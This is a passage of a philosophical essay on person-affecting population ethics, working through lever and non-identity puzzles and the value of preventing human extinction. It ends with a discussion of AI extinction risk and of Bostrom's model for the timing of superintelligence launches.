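If only A and C are available, A harms nobody, so it is permissible. Adding B gives Ella a complaint against A, but she is even worse off in C, so it would be strange if her complaint made C obligatory. At least one of A and B should therefore be permissible, unless every option is wrong. But A leaves one person with a bad life when everyone could have had a good one. And B leaves each of the others worse off by 999 than they could have been, and we can make both their number and their loss as large as we like.

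Permitting B seems to be the least bad response, and Campbell thinks so too. One might justify it by giving Ella absolute priority, because she exists in any case and the others don't. Campbell objects that this goes too far. Suppose Josie, who also exists in any case, could be at 100 with nobody else, at 101 alongside people at 1, or at 99 alongside the same people at 99. Absolute priority would require the second option for the sake of one or two units of Josie's welfare. A defender could instead give absolute priority only to sparing people bad lives. That would permit B without implying anything about Josie's case, but no loss to people with good lives, however large, could then outweigh a small improvement in a bad one.

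### Two-Shot Non-Identity

Wide views can easily handle Expanded Non-Identity. They already forbid creating Amy alone when the only alternative is creating Bobby alone, so they can require creating Bobby alone on the full menu without implying that adding an impermissible option can make a previously permissible one impermissible. Thornley's objection to wide views concerns choices made one after another.

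Suppose an agent first decides whether to create Amy at 1 or nobody, and later decides whether to create Bobby at 100 or nobody. A person-affecting view permits either option in each decision considered separately. But an agent who creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby produces an outcome that a wide view forbids in a single choice between creating Amy and creating Bobby.

Thornley imagines an agent with two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from being created. At first, the agent may pull one lever and then the other. Then someone ties the levers together, so the agent must pull both or neither. The choice is now between Amy alone and Bobby alone, and pulling both is wrong. It seems odd that tying the levers together could make it wrong.

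Suppose instead that pulling both levers is wrong even when they are separate. Then what the agent may do now depends on what they did before, perhaps many years ago. A friend who asks us whether to have a child would need to tell us about their earlier decisions. If the friend already has a child who is worse off than the new child would be, the friend must have the new child. If the friend once declined to have a child who would have been even happier, the friend must not have the new child, however wonderful its life would be.

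These two problems are connected, and Thornley shows that no wide view can avoid both:

1. When the levers are tied together, pulling both is wrong, because the view is wide.
2. If tying them makes no difference, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate. An agent who has already pulled the left lever must therefore not pull the right one.
3. If past choices make no difference, an agent who has not pulled the left lever must not pull the right one either.
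4. Pulling the right lever is declining to create Bobby, so the agent must create Bobby, contrary to every person-affecting view.

Frick's account appears to fit the first pattern, in which the tying matters. The contrastive reason applies if the agent is going to create someone. Once Amy exists, the agent is choosing between creating Bobby and creating nobody else, and has no contrastive reason to create him.

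### Replies on behalf of wide views

Menu-dependence offers one way to defend the difference the rope makes. Thornley credits the philosopher Olle Risberg with suggesting that tying the levers together matters because it removes two options: creating both people and creating neither. Creating Amy alone could be permissible when those options are available and wrong when they are not. Thornley replies with a case in which four buttons create Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. The suggestion implies that the agent may press the button for Amy alone, even though the button for Bobby alone is right beside it. This is against the spirit of a wide view, so the suggestion doesn't help much.

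St Jules proposes a better version. Before doing anything, the agent should consider all available sequences of choices. Any sequence that ends with Amy alone is wrong because another ends with Bobby alone. This gives the same verdict for the buttons, the tied levers and the separate levers. But once the agent has created Amy, no remaining choice leads to Bobby alone, so declining to create Bobby becomes permissible. If the agent acted wrongly, the mistake was creating Amy without committing to create Bobby later.

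St Jules compares this with another example of Parfit's, in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the driver can tell that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the hitchhiker has no further reason to pay, so it is important to commit beforehand. EJT answers that the hitchhiker's commitment is good for the hitchhiker, whereas it is unclear whom a commitment to create Bobby would benefit. It does nothing for Amy, and if it is good for Bobby, existing must be better for him than not existing, which makes it harder to deny that we should create him in the first place. St Jules responds that the commitment needn't be better for either of them, because it is better by the standards of the wide view.

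That response is consistent, but Thornley's proof still applies to it. An agent who has created Amy and made no commitment may now prevent Bobby's existence by pulling the second lever, even though pulling both levers together would have been impermissible. St Jules accepts this difference and doesn't find it very objectionable, because the options have changed. How serious the problem is therefore depends on whether we judge the whole plan or each step as it arrives.

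Lukas Gloor, another commenter, questions whether a theory has to give precise answers about possible people. On his view, we can care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, as long as we show possible people some minimal consideration. Creating Amy at 1 is objectionable if we could easily have created Bobby at 100 instead, because if neither knew which of them might be created, neither would have recommended creating only the person at 1. But the objection weakens as the alternative becomes more burdensome, so it is much stronger when having a healthier child means waiting a few months than when it means waiting fifteen years.

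This explains why we might judge a careless decision more harshly than an unlucky sequence of decisions. It also makes the agent's intentions important, but Thornley doubts that intentions can determine whether an act is permissible, as opposed to whether the agent is to blame. Gloor's approach is most persuasive as an account of how prospective parents should think, and less helpful for deciding whether pulling the second lever is wrong.

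### When permissibility depends on the choice itself

A verdict can depend on three different things: past choices, the menu of options, or which option the agent now takes. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) criticize theories whose verdicts depend on the option taken. The main example is moral actualism, which permits an act if no alternative would be better for the people who actually exist, including those whom the agent's choice brings into existence.

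In their central case, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. She wants a child anyway, and she could first take a cure that would be a great burden to her.

| Option | Wilma | Pebbles, her child |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | does not exist |
| Child without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Child after the cure | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma has no child, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off having Pebbles without the cure. Remaining childless is therefore wrong. If she has Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles counts too, and this is also wrong because their combined welfare is 11 when it could have been 12. Wilma can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the cure and having Pebbles, which leaves her 8 units worse off than if she had remained childless. The theory thus requires her to have a happy child at great personal sacrifice, even though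 it was meant to explain why people need not have happy children.

Menu-dependence doesn't cause the problem, since the menu is the same throughout. The harm-minimizing view is menu-dependent, but its verdict on Wilma's options doesn't depend on which one she chooses. On this view, having no child does 2 units of harm, having Pebbles without the cure 11, and having Pebbles after the cure 10, so Wilma should remain childless.

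## Human extinction and the priority of AI risk

If humanity survives, enormously more people may exist. EJT presents an argument by the philosopher Tomi Francis against being neutral about creating them. The argument starts with a case in which a hundred people exist and we could add ten billion more.

| Outcome | The hundred existing people | Ten billion new people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | do not exist |
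| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B is better than A, because the existing people gain and the new people have good lives. C is better than B, because a hundred people lose 1 unit each while ten billion gain 59 each. By transitivity, C is better than A. The only difference between A and C is that C contains ten billion extra happy people, so adding happy people can make the world better. Narveson claims that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. This doesn't block the argument, because each step benefits people who exist in both of the outcomes it compares.

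The harm-minimizing view accepts both steps as claims about what we must choose. If only A and B are available, A does 100 units of harm and B does none, so we must choose B. If only B and C are available, B does 590 billion units and C does 100, so we must choose C. When all three are available, A and C each do 100 units, because both leave the hundred existing people at 40 when they could have had 41. We may therefore choose either, and the ten billion happy lives again give us no reason to prefer C.

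A drawback of this reply is that A is wrong when B is the only alternative but permissible when C is also available, even though C does nothing for the existing people that A doesn't do. The view violates Property α here, whereas in the mere addition case it violated only Aizerman's axiom.

EJT is unconvinced by a similar reply about goodness, on which B is no longer better than A once C is available, because B then harms the ten billion or treats them unjustly. Everyone in B has the same good life, so it is hard to see an injustice serious enough to favour A, where the existing people are worse off and the others never live. B also harms the ten billion only in a technical sense. If you could give a stranger nothing, £10 or £11, and you gave £10, the stranger would have less than they could have had, but you wouldn't have harmed them in the ordinary sense.

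A defender can answer that nobody has to choose A over B, because C is available and leaves the ten billion with no complaint. That explains why B is wrong but not why A is permissible, since in A the existing people each give up a unit and nobody gets anything in return.

### An unequal future, an equal future or none

In Francis's case, creating nobody is merely permissible. Creating nobody can become obligatory when we can also choose how to distribute future welfare. Suppose we can create three people at levels 1, 2 and 3, three people at level 2 each, or nobody. If only one of the two populated futures is available, nobody in it is harmed, and we may choose either that future or extinction. If both are available, saturating counterpart relations match the person at 1 in the unequal future with somebody at 2 in the equal one, and somebody at 2 in the equal future with the person at 3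 in the unequal one. Choosing either populated future then does 1 unit of harm and choosing extinction does none, so we must choose extinction.

This is Asymmetric Creation on a larger scale. The harms would stay the same even if we added 100 to every welfare level, and the result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose we line up the people in each of two equally large futures from worst off to best off. A future avoids harm only if everyone in it is at least as well off as the person in the same place in the other future. If one tax policy is better for the people at the bottom and another is better for the people at the top, neither future avoids harm.

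Extinction would also harm people who are already alive. Suppose that each of eight billion people would lose 40 units, and that they would fare equally well in both populated futures. Extinction then does 320 billion units of harm. Each populated future does 1 unit of harm for every three future people, so extinction minimizes harm if the future would contain more than 960 billion people in this pattern. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, suggests that there might be 10^16 future people if things go smoothly, which is about ten thousand times as many.

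The result depends on how we match people across the two futures. If the futures share no individuals and we use ordinary identity, nobody in either future could have been better off. Future people are then not harmed, and the 320 billion units make survival the better option. Since most large policies change who will be born, ordinary identity would avoid the problem in most real cases, but it would also bring back the narrow verdicts that saturating counterparts were meant to prevent.

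### Bad lives in a good future

An older objection, discussed by the philosophers Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug, needs only two options, which are to go on having children or to let humanity die out. If people have children, most of their descendants will be happy, but a few will have lives not worth living. According to the procreation asymmetry, the miserable lives count against continuing and the happy ones don't count in favour. It seems to follow that we should let humanity die out. With the same illustrative loss to existing people, and one future person in a hundred at −10, extinction would minimize harm if the future would otherwise contain more than 3.2 trillion people.

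Meacham thinks this is a bad test of the asymmetry, because our reactions to extinction also reflect other things, such as people's desire for children, a supposed right to procreate and the value of the species. He offers a case meant to avoid these influences, in which a deity is going to create a world of well-off people who will propagate indefinitely. The deity could also add two more people, one extremely happy and one whose life is not quite worth living. Meacham no longer finds it counterintuitive that the deity should leave the pair out.

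He also argues that the objection usually fails in realistic cases. Having a child and not having one both have far-reaching effects that may leave some people worse off, and we have no reason to expect more harm from having the child. This is a good reply for a single couple, but it is much weaker when the choice is whether humanity continues, because after extinction there would be no more people to harm.

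Meacham's suggestion to measure harm by expected welfare is more promising. Parents can't be certain that their child will have a good life, but if the child's expected welfare is positive, having the child does no harm in this sense. We could extend the idea to the whole future. If each future person has a 99% chance of a welfare of 50 and a 1% chance of −10, their expected welfare is 49.4, and creating them does no harm. Choosing either the unequal or the equal future is also harmless if each person is equally likely to occupy any position, because everyone's expected welfare is then 2 in both.

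This avoids favoring extinction, but it depends heavily on our not knowing who would be miserable. In a population of 3.2 trillion, about 32 billion people almost certainly would be. If we knew who they were, their misery would count against creating them, and it is hard to see why it should count for nothing when we don't.

Other person-affecting theories let good lives offset bad ones. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam, who represents the current generation, has a welfare of 10 whatever we do, and we can add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, who would be at −1. Thomas borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The happiness of Eve and Cain can't require us to create the three, but it might justify doing so. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, develops a similar theory. In this theory,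 if someone would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, the suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create them, and the happiness gives us a permitting reason to create them. Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, and denies only that the happiness of possible people is a source of it.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) answers Holtug in terms of goodness. The objection assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, which defenders of neutrality have independent reasons to reject. Suppose that in outcome A one person exists at welfare level 5. Outcome B adds two people at 1 each, which is neutral. Outcome C instead adds the same two people at −1 and 5. C is plausibly better than B, since one person gains 4 and the other loses only 2. If A were better than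 C, it would by transitivity also be better than B, contrary to neutrality. So adding a bad life together with a good one need not make the world worse. This answer isn't available to the harm-minimizing view, because its pairwise verdicts aren't transitive and it requires us to choose A when the only options are A and C.

### What survival is worth

To decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction, a cost-benefit analyst needs to multiply the reduction in risk by the value of survival. On the harm-minimizing view, that value depends on which options are on the menu. Suppose the future would contain three trillion people in the pattern 1, 2, 3. If extinction is the only alternative, survival does 320 billion fewer units of harm. If the equal future is also possible, the unequal future does a trillion units of harm, 680 billion more than extinction. The analyst would have to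 decide which distributions of welfare were available before saying whether preventing extinction was worth anything.

This instability comes entirely from people who may never exist. When the same people exist in every option, the total of their peaks is the same for each, so the option that harms them least is the one that gives them the most welfare. Adding an option then doesn't change how the others compare.

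In more recent work, Frick makes goodness itself menu-dependent. Mogensen objects that outcomes can arise without anyone choosing them. If an asteroid that nobody can deflect might hit the Earth, there is no menu of options, but we can still ask whether it would be worse if it hit. A view about permissibility alone avoids this objection, but it leaves open how bad the impact would be.

In *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) contrasts a "dismissive" view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering it involves, with a "serious" view, on which the loss of future lives is astronomically bad. Greaves traces the dismissive view to person-affecting rankings of outcomes and rejects it because no such ranking seems coherent. That argument doesn't apply to views that are only about permissibility. The dismissive view also leaves out the remaining years that extinction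 would take from people now alive, which person-affecting views can count.

### The reasons that remain

Reducing the risk of imminent extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million existing people in expectation, or 320 million years of life if each would otherwise live another 40 years. A government could justify a large programme on these grounds alone. But if survival would lead to 10^16 future lives, the same reduction adds ten trillion lives in expectation, over a million times as many. Someone who counts only existing people will therefore pay much less for a given reduction in risk. They will also think that a catastrophe that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone.

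Frick offers another reason. As Mogensen explains, Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that responding properly to something valuable includes caring that it continues to exist. This view fits the common attitude of wanting humanity to continue without wanting there to be as many people as possible.

Mogensen has two main doubts. The first is that neutrality can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose one person is at 5, and we could raise them to 6 while adding someone at 1. This can't be better than doing nothing, because it is worse than having both people at 5, which only adds a good life to the original outcome and so, according to neutrality, doesn't improve on it. If adding one life can cancel an existing person's gain, adding trillions might cancel the value of preserving humanity.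 The second doubt is whether humanity deserves this attitude, given our capacity for evil and the number of other species we have destroyed.

The first doubt is less of a problem for someone who takes Frick's argument to give us a reason to act, without claiming that one outcome is better. But they still have to say how strong that reason is. Since that reason doesn't grow with the number of future people, it can't simply replace the value that a total utilitarian places on their lives.

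Thomas addresses how these reasons behave under uncertainty, using three principles for choices between two options:

- Only each person's chances of each pair of welfare levels matter, where a pair consists of their level under one option and their level under the other.
- Within each possible state of the world, only the number of people who face each pair matters, not who they are.
- Copying everyone's interests, so that twice as many people have the same pattern of gains and losses, changes nothing.

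Thomas shows that, given these principles, what a theory implies about cases without risk determines what it implies about risky ones. For example, if we should maximize total welfare when there is no risk, we should maximize expected total welfare under risk.

Thomas then sketches a wide theory that is also "hard", meaning it forbids adding happy people if doing so makes people who would exist anyway even slightly worse off. The theory counts changes in the welfare of people who exist under both options. It also compares the remaining people in the smaller population with an equal number from the larger one. Any extra people count only if their lives would be bad. In risky cases, the theory uses expected numbers of people and expected welfare.

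This theory gives very different weights to saving the future and improving it. If extinction would happen only because nobody had more children, we could not justify making existing people even slightly worse off to prevent it. But if 10^16 people will exist either way, raising their average welfare by a thousandth of a unit is worth ten trillion units, about thirty times the illustrative loss to existing people from extinction, even if the improvement changes who is born. Thomas expects that a great many views will support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. The theory covers only choices between two options, because "ought to choose" does not seem to be transitive under the asymmetry. For larger menus, Thomas suggests adapting methods from voting theory, where similar cycles arise.

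### Extinction, suffering and the timing of advanced AI

Greaves lists artificial intelligence among the human-made extinction risks. On a person-affecting view, how bad an AI catastrophe would be depends heavily on what it leaves behind. If AI killed everyone and no sentient beings remained, existing people would lose the rest of their lives, worth 320 billion units in the running example. If AI systems also created a trillion digital minds, each with a welfare of −10, that would add ten trillion units of harm. This could also happen if humans survive. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds if we saw them mainly as tools, and that people could copy such minds cheaply.

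On person-affecting views, preventing AI from creating miserable lives can matter far more than preventing extinction. EJT worries that if these views are false but widely believed, humanity might get through the transition to advanced AI safely and then create far too few happy people.

Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when we should launch superintelligent AI if we consider only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, but that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold falls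 to 33%.

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show that we should accept such risks if we could wait. In Bostrom's model, waiting allows safety research to continue, but about 2.5% of existing people die each year. If the risk is currently 20%, a year's delay benefits existing people on average only if it reduces the risk by at least roughly 2 percentage points. Someone who also valued 10^16 possible future lives would wait for a far smaller reduction.

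Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, but it is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. When the model assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers can study the finished system, it often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. Giving less weight to extra years in an already long life favours somewhat more caution, while giving priority to the worst off favours speed, since the old and the sick have less time to wait. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

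In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic expects people to cite the paper in support of acceleration even though it recommends no particular policy. A reply there defends the person-affecting stance as one component of a more complex ethical view, not as the correct view overall.

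Even someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry should not rely on Bostrom's thresholds, because they leave out bad lives that AI might create. Suppose each year of an existing person's life counts as one unit, and a failed launch would kill everyone and create the trillion miserable minds. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 51%, or to about 1% with a hundred trillion such minds.
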